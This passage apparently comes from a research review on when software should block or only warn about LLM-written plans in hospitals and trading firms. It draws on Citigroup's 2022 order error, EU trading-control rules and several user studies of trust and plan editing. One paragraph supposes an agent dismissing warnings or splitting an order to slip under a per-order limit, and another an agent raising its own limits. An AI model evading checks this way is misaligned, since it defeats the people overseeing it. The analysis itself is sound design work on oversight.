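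The firm had a hard block on the value of each order, set at $2 billion, but none on the total. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The New York desk had had a block on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup changed several limits within two weeks:

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
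|---|---|---|
| Total value of a sale, block | None | $4 billion |
| Value of each order, block | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Size of each order compared with a normal day's trading in the share, block | None for this type of order | 95% |
| Price change that suspends trading in a share | 15% | 5% |

The lower limit on each order would not have been enough by itself, because 349 orders of $250 million add up to $87 billion. An expert who wants to limit the total has to state that limit separately. A model could likewise keep every invoice under €10,000 and still pay one supplier €90,000 in a week.

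The FCA criticised the long list of warnings, which was badly designed. But the last pop-up was short and showed the correct figure, and the trader still clicked "OK". Better warnings would have helped, though perhaps not enough. A colleague who hadn't typed the order and didn't expect a particular number might have been more likely to notice the mistake.

### When a block breaks a plan

Citigroup's hard blocks removed 58 orders and let the other 291 continue. Stopping more would have been better there, but in other plans, stopping only some steps is worse than stopping none.

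The PRA describes a case from May 2018 in which a client was moving its shares to Citigroup from another bank. The transfer required the firm to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price, so the two orders would have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got one part, for 2 million shares, to the exchange before the close, with no sale to offset it. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

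Each block correctly applied the exchange's rule, but the orders were safe only as a pair. The expert who writes a rule must therefore specify whether it stops one step, the steps that depend on it, or the whole plan. For example, a block on the penicillin in the earlier sepsis plan should send the whole plan back for a substitute drug.

### The limits that regulators require

Firms that trade by algorithm can't choose freely between blocks and warnings. *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of the technical standards known as RTS 6, lists controls that a firm must apply before an order reaches a market:

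- price collars, which block orders outside a set range of prices
- a maximum value and a maximum number of shares for an order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange, so that a faulty program can't flood it
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches it off
- blocks on orders from traders who lack permission for that product, and on orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits.

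Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it. The standards don't give amounts, so each firm sets its own. Citigroup's $2 billion limit shows that a firm can have the right type of limit but set it too high to be useful. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires exchanges to run their own blocks on price, value and volume.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on these rules for national supervisors. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the briefing isn't binding. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI explicitly, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

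The FCA defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order, with little or no human intervention. An LLM agent that chose and sent its own orders would appear to fit this definition. A wealth manager who reviews each trade in an LLM's draft might fall outside it, although ESMA regards it as best practice for firms to consider using the same controls in such cases.

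### A test for choosing

In both cases, a block prevented mistakes that warnings let through, but it could also stop something that should have gone ahead. A simple calculation shows when the first effect outweighs the second. Let p be the share of alarms in which the plan really is wrong, and w the share of wrong plans that people correct after a mere warning. Let H be the average harm from a wrong plan that goes ahead, and D the average cost of holding up a sound one. A block is better than a warning if

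p(1 − w)H > (1 − p)D

The left side is the harm from wrong plans that people carry out despite the warning, and the right side is the harm from delaying sound plans. The formula assumes that a block stops every wrong plan and that dismissing a warning takes no time or effort.

Suppose that a rule raises 100 alarms a year and that a warning stops 30% of wrong plans. If 80 of the 100 plans are wrong, a block stops 56 more of them than a warning would but delays 20 sound ones. The block is worth having even if a wrong plan does somewhat less damage than a delay. If only ten plans are wrong, the block stops seven more and delays 90 sound ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong plan does at least about 13 times as much damage as a delay.

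Rules based on predictions often produce many false alarms. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that helps bank staff assess loan applicants. Its statistical model marks an applicant as a likely defaulter if the estimated risk is 23% or more. The scores reported for loans issued in 2018 imply that blocking every marked applicant would turn away about three borrowers who would repay for every one who would default. In CredWise, a human reviewer makes the final decision.

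An expert will rarely know p or w when she writes a rule, but she can usually answer four questions about it. How large is the harm, and can anyone undo it? How often will the rule stop a sound plan? What are the consequences of waiting? Is there a legitimate exception?

A warning is enough if the harm is small or easy to reverse, and asking for a reason when someone overrides it gives the firm something to review later. A rule should block a plan if the harm is serious, false alarms are rare and no exception is legitimate. If the harm is serious but some exceptions are legitimate, the plan should need a second approval. If the plan can't wait for that approval, it is better to warn the expert, ask for a reason and review the decision afterward. A rule that mostly stops sound plans needs rewriting before anyone decides how strict to make it.

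If the expert can write the exception into the rule, as with the 15-minute limit on waiting for blood cultures, fewer sound plans will break the rule, so a stricter response becomes reasonable.

### Four rules

The table applies the test to two rules from each sector. The ratings are judgments, and a hospital or firm could reasonably differ.

| Rule | Harm | False alarms | Cost of waiting | Legitimate exception | Response |
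|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warfarin with trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole | Bleeding | Few | High for some patients | Yes, in some patients | Second approval, with a time limit |
| Blood cultures before the antibiotic in septic shock | A less informative test | Some | Very high | Yes, if drawing blood takes too long | Warning with a stated reason |
| No sale above $4 billion in total | Large losses within minutes | Very few | Usually low | Rare | Block |
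| No buying back shares within 30 days of selling them at a loss | A postponed tax deduction | Some | Usually low | Yes, if the client accepts the tax cost | Warning with a stated reason |

The drug pair is the hardest of the four. Strom and colleagues' block already allowed an exception through the pharmacy, so it was close to a second approval. Prescribers had to call the pharmacy themselves, a method chosen to be inconvenient, and treatment still came too late for four patients. After the trial, the hospitals used a system in which ordering both drugs prompts a pharmacist to call the prescriber. This is less likely to delay urgent treatment, but the trial's second group also relied on pharmacists, and few of its prescribers dropped the order within ten minutes. Some may have changed it later, after a call.

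A compromise would be to hold the order, alert the pharmacist at once, and let the prescriber release it with a written reason if nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes. No trial has shown that this works better. The time limit should depend on the patient, because someone who needs the antibiotic today cannot wait as long as someone starting warfarin as a precaution.

Asking why blood cultures were not taken must not delay the antibiotic. A nurse could give the drug first and record "no usable vein" afterwards.

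A $4 billion limit on the total would have stopped the $444 billion sale, but it is 69 times the $58 million that the trader intended, so a mistaken $3 billion sale would still pass. Citigroup also had a soft limit of $100 million on the total, so the only check on sales between $100 million and $4 billion was a warning that the trader could dismiss alone. A firm could require a colleague's approval for sales in that range. This would take a few minutes per trade, and the firm could raise the lower limit if large sales were routine.

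The software also needs a way to handle rules it can't evaluate. On 2 May, prices were missing, so the warning about the total appeared without a number. If a rule can block a plan, the software should hold the plan when a price is missing or an allergy record is empty, until someone supplies the information. If a rule only warns, the software can report what is missing and let the plan continue.

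When an LLM writes the plan, a false block on a draft does less harm than one on a typed order, because the model can try again before any patient or client is waiting. An expert can therefore be stricter with drafts than with steps that are about to happen, as long as she checks that the model hasn't satisfied the rule by dropping something the plan needs. Warnings are riskier with an agent, because an agent that receives one might dismiss it, as the trader did, or split a large order into small ones that each pass. The warning therefore has to go to a person, and the limit has to apply to the combined total of the orders. These arguments are based on how the systems work, and neither the trial nor the trading case tested them.

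### Who may override a rule, and what to record

A hard block can allow exceptions. The PRA defines it as one that an individual trader can't override, which leaves room for others to do so. Under RTS 6, a firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order, and a designated person has to authorise it. Citigroup adopted a similar safeguard after the loss in 2018, requiring a senior desk head's approval for any order without a price limit.

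The same principle would suit plans written by an LLM. The person who asked for a plan shouldn't lift a block on it, and the agent shouldn't be able to. In a hospital, a pharmacist could release a blocked drug. At night there may be only one physician and no pharmacist, so the hospital needs to name a substitute in advance or use a warning instead of a block.

Changing a limit is also an override, and a more powerful one, because it affects every later plan. In March 2020 Citigroup raised the price change that suspends trading in a share from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the incident more than two years later. An expiry date would have forced someone to review it. Each rule also needs someone responsible for it. In the sample of trading firms examined for the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025),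 the ownership of controls was sometimes poorly defined, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

For each alarm, a useful record would contain:

- the rule, and the limit in force at the time
- the data that the software used, and anything that was missing
- what the screen showed
- who overrode the rule, when, and for what reason
- what happened to the patient, payment or trade.

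If a firm records the reasons for overrides and their outcomes, it can estimate how many alarms were false and whether the overrides were appropriate. It can use those estimates to decide whether to change a warning to a block or a block to a warning. A record of what the screen showed also matters, because the same event can be described as a trader seeing 711 warnings or seeing 18 lines.

Counting alarms over time also helps, because a broken rule can be mistaken for good behaviour. During the trial in *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, a programming error disrupted notifications to prescribers for the last seven months. A hospital that expects 20 alarms a week and gets two should check the software before concluding that staff are making fewer errors.

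Research on trading agents offers less guidance on which decisions to keep for people. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes a shift towards fully autonomous agents. It counts how many of the 80 systems tested on trading decisions reported practices such as accounting for transaction costs, which 47 did. Human approval isn't among the practices counted, though the survey's account of risk control includes supervisory compliance checks. CredWise does reserve a decision for a person, but it is about lending rather than trading.

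The rules on algorithmic trading are more specific, and they reserve other decisions for people besides the release of blocked orders. Under RTS 6, the system switches off a strategy that reaches its limit on repetitions, and only a designated member of staff can switch it on again. The FCA also lists a requirement that someone designated by senior management authorize any deployment or substantial update of a trading system. A firm that uses an LLM agent could also reserve changes to the limits for people, because a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it.

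## Does stating rules make people trust a plan more?

An expert's trust affects which plans she redoes and which she reads closely, though blocks and warnings can stop a bad plan whether or not she trusts the software. Stating rules might raise her trust because the plans now follow her rules, which is a good reason, or only because she feels more in charge.

The most direct evidence comes from three small studies of VeriPlan and U-Define, run by the team that built them, with 12, 12 and 6 participants. People mostly rated the systems more highly when they could state rules, and in interviews they described trusting a system that followed those rules. But none of the studies measured trust with a questionnaire or tested whether the plans people trusted deserved it.

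### VeriPlan: people wanted to see the rules

For the VeriPlan study, Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people through university mailing lists. Their average age was 25, and five of them had little or no experience with LLMs. Each person worked on two of three tasks: scheduling a busy week, cooking for guests with different diets, and the hospital puzzle described earlier, in which a counsellor escorts three relatives who can't all be left together. They did each task with four versions of the system, in random order:

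- the full version, in which users confirm or correct the rules, set their strictness with sliders, and get a formal check of the plan
- a version without the sliders
- a version without the step in which users confirm or correct the rules
- a language model alone.

After each version, participants rated output quality, usefulness, ease of use and satisfaction on seven-point scales. The table shows where the full version scored significantly higher. Each figure is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. A dash means the difference was not significant.

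| Full version compared with | Quality | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | – | .047 | – | – |
| No confirming of rules | .0011 | .009 | .007 | – |
| Language model alone | .0013 | .0257 | .0101 | – |

The version without confirmation still had a formal check, but five participants gave up on it after at most two attempts because it had misread their rules and they couldn't correct the errors. One said that without a way to verify the rules, "I can't trust the material it produces". That reaction is sensible, since a check against the wrong rule doesn't show that the plan follows the right one. It also suggests that a hospital or firm would gain little trust by adding a model checker that its staff can't inspect. It is unclear whether people preferred this version to the language model alone, because Lee and colleagues compared each version only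 with the full one.

When using the language model alone, eight participants complained that they had to find the errors themselves. One admitted that they might have "just accepted its answer" if they had been paying less attention. A formal check could reduce this over-reliance, or people could over-rely on the check instead and accept whatever passes it. Participants called the model checker a "safety net", which fits either possibility. Lee and colleagues said they wanted to evaluate reliance, but they report no measure of it.

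With the sliders, people can feel in control while losing some protection. Six participants raised the strictness of rules that the model kept breaking and lowered it for rules it already followed, because they wanted to direct its attention. But a lower setting also made VeriPlan less likely to check a rule.

Another participant, on the hospital task, gave a setting of 70% to the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor, to negotiate "like in real-life decisions". In the task, this rule was part of the hospital's safety protocol. A clinician accountable for breaking the protocol might not have treated the rule as negotiable, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to professionals.

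### U-Define: what hard and soft rules each added

The first U-Define study also had 12 everyday users from university mailing lists. Lee and colleagues asked each to plan a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, again with four versions in random order. One version had both hard and soft rules, one had only soft rules, one only hard rules, and one neither, so users could only put their wishes in the prompt. Each session lasted 15 minutes. Lee and colleagues collected ratings and counted how often people went back to fix their rules or wishes.

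In this table, a dash means that Lee and colleagues report no significant difference.

| Full version compared with | Quality | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rules only | – | – | – | Fewer (.0176) |
| Hard rules only | – | Higher (.0074) | Higher (.0413) | More (.0008) |
| No rules | Higher (.0037) | Higher (.0003) | Higher (.0052) | Fewer (below .0001) |

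People clearly preferred stating both hard and soft rules to stating none. For a clinician or accountant, the comparison with soft rules alone is more important, because it isolates the effect of adding hard rules and their formal check. Those ratings did not differ significantly, so they don't show that people value a formally checked plan more than one that a language model has scored against their preferences. However, with 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and people did need fewer corrections when they had hard rules.

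Users of hard rules alone made the fewest corrections, but the interviews suggest that this may not be a sign of better plans. Each check took about three minutes, so a 15-minute session had room for about five, and several participants said that the rigid rules gave them little reason to experiment. Users of soft rules alone got quick feedback and tried many combinations. The number of corrections therefore depends on how long people are willing to wait as well as on how good the plans are.

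Nine participants wrote their hard rules first and then adjusted the details with soft ones. Five also turned a soft rule into a hard one after a plan had ignored it. This does little harm in a holiday plan. But in the discharge plan described earlier, a physician who made her preference for morning appointments a hard rule just to emphasize it would be telling the software to reject a plan with an afternoon clinic visit, even if that was the only one available.

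Some of the significant results in the two tables are also weaker than they look. The test that Lee and colleagues used adjusts for comparing three versions with the full one, but not for making those comparisons on several measures. A simple adjustment is to divide the usual threshold of .05 by the number of measures, which gives .0125 for VeriPlan's four and .01 for U-Define's five. Five of VeriPlan's seven significant results and six of U-Define's eight would remain significant. The benefit of the sliders and the reduction in corrections compared with soft rules alone would not.

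### Six experts and too many rules

The second U-Define study is the closest to professional work. Its six experts had 3 to 32 years of experience, and each brought a task from their own job. Only one, a grant accountant, worked in finance, and none were clinicians.

Five of the six found the system useful. They relied mainly on hard rules, which they could write quickly, and often left soft rules blank because preferences were harder to put into words. Three used soft rules for small choices within the hard limits, such as table settings for different audiences.

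When reviewing a plan, the experts looked mainly at the list of hard rules it had broken. Two wanted to see this list before the plan, to decide whether the plan was worth reading. That would save time on plans that fail. But an empty list might lead experts to skim plans that pass, which would be risky because U-Define could not properly check many of their rules. Lee and colleagues don't report how carefully the experts read plans that had passed.

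All six experts struggled to remember and enter their rules. They had followed many of them for so long that they were on "autopilot", and there were too many to type in. Four experts also didn't know how much background the system needed. It scheduled a week to install a toilet, which normally takes a day, and got the length of an academic year wrong. Because of these problems and the limited time, four experts simplified their tasks and rules, so they rated easier plans than the ones they make at work.

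This burden could take up hours of a physician's time in a hospital. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a discharge plan needs 30 rules and that the physician takes 30 seconds to type and confirm each one. That is 15 minutes per patient, or five hours for 20 patients. If 27 of the rules are the same for everyone and the hospital saves them, the physician enters only the other three, which takes 90 seconds per patient, or half an hour for all 20.

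Five experts asked for templates or protocols that would fill in common rules. Three wanted the system to save plans and rules for reuse and collect feedback on how each plan turned out. Three of VeriPlan's users had made a similar request because that system lost their rules whenever they typed a new prompt. Two experts wanted to import rules from tools such as Excel and then review them. Lee and colleagues add that the software could prompt the expert to clarify ambiguous terms, flag suspicious durations, and draft a first set of rules for the expert to correct.

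The experts wanted templates that contained the rules themselves, whereas VeriPlan's were only patterns for formulas. A hospital's templates might include the rule "the pharmacist checks the list before any prescription goes out".

Nobody has yet tested these remedies in U-Define, and they have drawbacks. A mistake in a saved rule affects every later plan, and the rule may go out of date. An expert given 30 prefilled rules may confirm them without reading them, just as she might approve a plan without reading it. Importing rules is probably the safest remedy when a firm already maintains them elsewhere, such as in a list of restricted shares, because someone is already responsible for keeping that list correct.

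### Why one missed rule can outweigh many kept ones

In the interviews, people's trust depended heavily on whether the system followed their hard rules. Nine of the 12 everyday users were satisfied with how these rules worked, especially after testing them. One planned a wedding with and without a rule requiring formal portraits, and found that the system checked for the portraits consistently only when the rule was there. Another was pleased that a dinner plan put all the chopping, marinating and preheating before the cooking.

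Six participants described the opposite experience, because the system had misread a rule or the check had missed violations in a plan that broke several rules. One said that the system repeatedly failed to check one hard rule, and "that was a deal breaker for me". People tolerated similar failures with soft rules because they had never expected the system to follow every preference.

Since nine and six add up to more than the 12 participants, at least three people reported both satisfaction and frustration. A missed rule therefore doesn't end everyone's trust. Lee and colleagues don't report how many rules had to be followed before people trusted a plan, or whether anyone who lost trust regained it. The interviews therefore show that the asymmetry exists, but not how large it is.

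Research on other systems makes it plausible that breaking a rule labeled "hard" would affect users' trust more than keeping it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when language models refuse requests, cites earlier work by Grimes and colleagues in which violated expectations affected people's evaluations more than fulfilled ones. A hard label creates a strong expectation because it means that the system will not allow violations.

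Ordinary chatbots come with no such promise, and their users seem to adapt to errors more gradually. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) studied how 192 users in the German-speaking world dealt with false statements from language models. It describes trust as changing with experience. Users adjusted their expectations, often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, and usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking them.

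Losing all trust in the software after one missed violation can be an overreaction. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans break a hard rule, and that the software catches 16 of them and raises no false alarms. A physician who trusts only the plans that pass judges 96 of the 100 correctly. If she discovers one of the four misses and then distrusts every plan, she judges only 20 correctly. She would do better to keep using the check but also read the plans that pass it, looking particularly for violations of the rule it missed.

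She could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the check never fails. In the same example, the software misses a violation in four plans out of 100, so there is about a 66% chance that none of the first ten plans she sees contains a missed violation. Most users would therefore finish a trial that short without encountering a miss, even if they read every plan carefully.

Lee and colleagues advise designers to use hard rules sparingly, explain violations, and make sure the rules hold. Using few hard rules may work for planning a wedding, but the experts' work required many, and a patient's penicillin allergy is just as serious when the list is already long. Lee and colleagues also propose labeling the rules that the software can't fully check, which seems more practical for professionals because it limits the guarantees made to them.

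### Feeling in control and being protected

If setting rules makes people feel in control, their trust could rise even when the rules protect them poorly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared what people felt with what their rules achieved. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given the agent, while the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

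One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model had not already allowed. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model filtered the actions | Set rules |
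|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules had the weakest protection, yet their ratings of control did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. Their protection was weak mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, and when the agent did ask, they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

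It is less clear why they approved so many. Part of the gap could be a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests in it, so the requests went to less cautious participants. That can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. People may also have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask them why.

The difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action, about 20 percentage points after adjustment, held up when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the filtered group did not. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited some people only for the rules group, though the result was similar without them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules is itself harmful. The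 four categories were also very broad. An accountant who writes "ask me before spending money" still has to decide each time, while a specific rule such as "never release a payment before the phone call" settles something in advance.

Yan measured perceived control but not trust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both in a larger experiment with 450 people, reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. People trusted an agent less when it used their personal information. Their trust fell less if the agent handed control back whenever it detected a possible privacy leak, and this design also made them feel more in control. Participants didn't write rules for plans, so the result is only indirect evidence about rule-setting. Together, the two experiments give a reason for concern, because a sense of control seems to support trust,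 and people can have that sense while a system lets through actions they never requested.

### Whether trust followed correctness

The VeriPlan and U-Define studies can't settle that concern, because their questionnaires recorded how good people thought the plans were. Lee and colleagues don't report an independent assessment of participants' final plans. A person who rated a plan highly after it passed the check may have been right, or may have missed the same error as the software.

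*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured trust and judgment, although its participants didn't state any rules. Thirty people recruited online looked at plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A conventional planner produced only correct plans, while GPT-4o's plans were correct half the time. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and decided whether to accept each plan, with a bonus for deciding correctly.

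Before people learned whether a plan was correct, their average trust was 5.7 for the conventional planner and 4.0 for GPT-4o. Afterward, it was 6.3 and 3.9. People therefore trusted the better planner more. Some of the earlier gap may reflect experience, since people saw two plans from each planner and knew whether the first was correct when they rated the second. They judged GPT-4o's plans correctly about 76% of the time.

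In another version, GPT-4o's plans came with an explanation that named the faulty step, much like a list of broken rules. Correct judgments rose to 88%, but trust did not change significantly, so measuring trust alone would have missed the improvement. This is a limited test of explanations, because each one also stated whether the plan was right, and people read it before deciding. Even with that information, they misjudged about one plan in eight.

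The evidence on rules also comes from a single team testing its own systems, and in both projects the first author did the initial coding of the interviews. The six experts in the U-Define study had no other version to compare it with. The two systems ran mainly on GPT-4, and a newer model would probably break fewer rules. That could build trust faster, but would also make the remaining violations more surprising.

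No other group seems to have replicated these studies, and no published study seems to have asked clinicians or bankers to state rules for an LLM's plans and then measured their trust. If a plan missed a rule, a physician might lose trust more quickly than someone planning a wedding, because the mistake could injure a patient. Or she might be more forgiving, because she is used to hospital software whose alerts are often wrong.

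## Does editing a plan help people trust it correctly?

No set of rules covers everything, so most tools for LLM plans also let the expert change the draft. This may make experts more willing to use the plan, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its output, even slightly. A paper by He and colleagues cites this finding as evidence that such adjustments can overcome algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on algorithms, which can keep people from handing over risky tasks such as payments.

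But people can use more plans without getting better at judging them. Suppose an accountant reviews 20 payment plans, 12 sound and 8 flawed. If she can't edit them, she is wary and uses only 10, of which 8 are sound and 2 are flawed. If she can edit them, she rewords a line in each, feels better about them, and uses 18, all 12 sound ones and 6 flawed ones. She judges 14 of the 20 plans correctly in both cases, but she uses three times as many flawed plans when she can edit them.

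In this example, her edits fixed nothing. But editing could also help her, because someone looking for things to change may read more critically. He and colleagues compared editing a plan to debugging a program and predicted that people who edited plans would become better at telling good plans from bad ones.

### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

The 248 people recruited online for their experiment each worked on six everyday tasks with the GPT-3.5-turbo agent: making two currency trades, making a credit card payment, arranging a television repair, setting an alarm, booking a pair of flights and arranging a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

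He and colleagues varied whether participants could edit the plan before it ran and whether they could step in while the agent carried it out. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Those who couldn't edit used the plan as GPT-3.5-turbo wrote it. Those who could step in saw each action before it happened and could let it go ahead, comment on it or choose a different one.

Participants then said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Written as a formula, the measure of calibrated trust described earlier is:

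calibrated trust = 1[yes, and quality = 5] + 1[no, and quality < 5]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a group's average is the share of plans that its members judged correctly.

Editing did not improve the score. The average was 0.51 in the group that could neither edit nor step in, and 0.50 in each of the other three. Neither editing nor stepping in made a significant difference to participants' answers on a trust questionnaire after the last task.

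Overall, people who were more involved reported a higher workload. Editing significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while stepping in affected effort and how well people thought they had performed. People who edited were also less confident about the planning than those who could neither edit nor step in, so the experiment gives no sign that working on a plan makes people overconfident in it.

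### Why half of the judgments were wrong

The 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans scored 0.50, a score they could also have got by guessing, because they trusted nearly every plan. Three of the six original plans were sound and three were flawed, so trusting all six would score exactly 0.50. The results for each task imply that these participants trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones.

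He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant found planning difficult and mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

However, the formula has a weakness, because it scores people's answers about the outcome against the quality of the plan. The card payment plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, so trusting it counted as wrong. Yet in the group that could neither edit nor step in, the payment succeeded 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, so trusting it counted as right, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary.

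A good plan did not guarantee a good result. The agent got the result wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan, or about a third. A physician who correctly judges a discharge plan to be sound can therefore still be wrong to expect the agent to handle the discharge correctly.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the execution and compared those answers with the actual results, which avoids the mismatch. The scores were somewhat better, at 0.64 to 0.66 in all four groups, but stepping in did not improve them. People with more experience of automated assistants did slightly worse on this measure (a correlation of −0.20), as did people who were generally inclined to trust such systems (−0.17). These correlations are weak, but they don't suggest that regular use makes people better judges.

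### A rescued trade and a damaged alarm

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. This table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Task | What was wrong | Neither | Stepping in only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | The plan had both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card payment | The plan never looked up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
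| Television repair | The plan had a needless last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Nothing | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Nothing | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | The agent chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan logs in to the account in step 1 and makes both trades in step 2. Because the agent took only one action per main step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Participants could fix this by using the button to split the step.

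Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Stepping in later didn't help, because by then participants could change an action but not add one. Editing led to a statistically significant improvement, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got both trades.

The alarm plan was already correct. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The plan set the weekday alarm, cancelled it for Thursday and set the Thursday evening alarm. Deleting the second step, for instance, would leave the Thursday morning alarm on. With automatic execution, editing cut the success rate from 95% to 75%. Among people whose edits hadn't made the plan worse, the rate was 94%, so the drop seems to have come from the edits themselves.

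The same thing happened to plan quality overall. Editing improved the currency plan but made the television repair plan and all three sound plans worse, and average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5. The true loss may have been slightly larger, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six original plans was that poor, so these participants must have made other plans worse by editing them.

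People can recognise some faults only while the agent is working, as in the trip task. The plan sensibly told the agent to show the itineraries and have one selected, but the agent then picked one that didn't match the request. People who could step in had a chance to notice, and their success rate was significantly higher, although more than three-quarters of them still got a wrong result.

### What an old model and lay users limit

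GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old. A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans, and the remaining flaws might be harder to spot. If fewer plans were flawed, people who trusted every plan would score above 0.50 without being any better at judging plans.

The participants also had little at stake. They earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. An accountant who would have to explain a missing currency trade to a client has far more reason to check step 2 carefully.

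However, professional knowledge might not have helped with these faults. The currency plan was financially sound, with both trades in the right order and for the right amounts. The fault lay in how the software turned steps into actions, and an accountant would have had to remember a rule from the tutorial to notice it. Experts are better placed than the software to recognize faults such as a wrong dose or a payment without a second approval. The experiment included no faults of that kind, so it can't show how well experts would edit plans in their own field.

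The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky task. If people read more carefully when money is involved, they might do even worse with flawed plans for everyday tasks.

### When the model does the rewriting

A user can also point to a problem and leave the rewriting to the model. Chen and colleagues tested a simple form of this in their study of the ball-moving robot, in which explanations had improved people's judgments but barely changed their trust. In another version of the study, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on. They then decided whether to accept the new plan.

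Participants' average trust in the planner was 4.5 out of 7 after the rewrite, compared with 3.9 for GPT-4o without rewriting. They judged 69% of the plans correctly, compared with 76% without rewriting. Neither difference was statistically significant with only 30 participants, so both could be chance. If the differences are real, rewriting led people to trust the planner more but judge its plans less accurately. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a planner given a second chance would correct itself. But the same model wrote both versions, and half of its plans were wrong.

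The researchers also prepared the explanations by hand, so they correctly identified each fault. Ordinary users wouldn't have that advantage, because a model's explanation of its own plan could present the mistake as correct.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that gives users more ways to edit a plan. It displays the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web searches and common sense. The arrows show which results each box needs from the others. Users can change boxes and arrows by hand, or ask the model to revise the whole plan. They can also select a few boxes for the model to revise, merge or split.

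Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory repaired flawed plans for answering questions that required several steps, such as finding the birthplaces of sports award winners and calculating the distance between them. They used AMBIPOM and a simpler version that offered only manual changes and revisions of the whole plan. Participants made slightly better plans with the simpler version, although He, Kim and colleagues had expected the opposite. AMBIPOM's extra tools did make the work easier, because merging and splitting took less mental effort than rearranging boxes by hand, and revising selected boxes took fewer messages.

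As participants gained experience, they trusted the model's help with merging and splitting more and checked less. Early in a session they inspected intermediate results carefully, but later they accepted results that merely looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which is reasonable, since sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. A pharmacist reviewing plans at the end of a shift would be tired too. These participants were also unusually well prepared, since they all used language models at least daily and reported usually verifying the output.

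Participants said that asking the model to revise the whole plan was like "rolling a dice", because it might break parts that already worked. A separate test suggests this fear was exaggerated. He, Kim and colleagues took sound plans, introduced faults, and gave the model an instruction for repairing each one. They then ran the repaired plans for mathematics problems.

| What the model did | Correct answers, all repairs | After rewording a step | After adding a missing step |
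|---|---|---|---|
| Saw and revised the whole plan | 84% | 86% | 86% |
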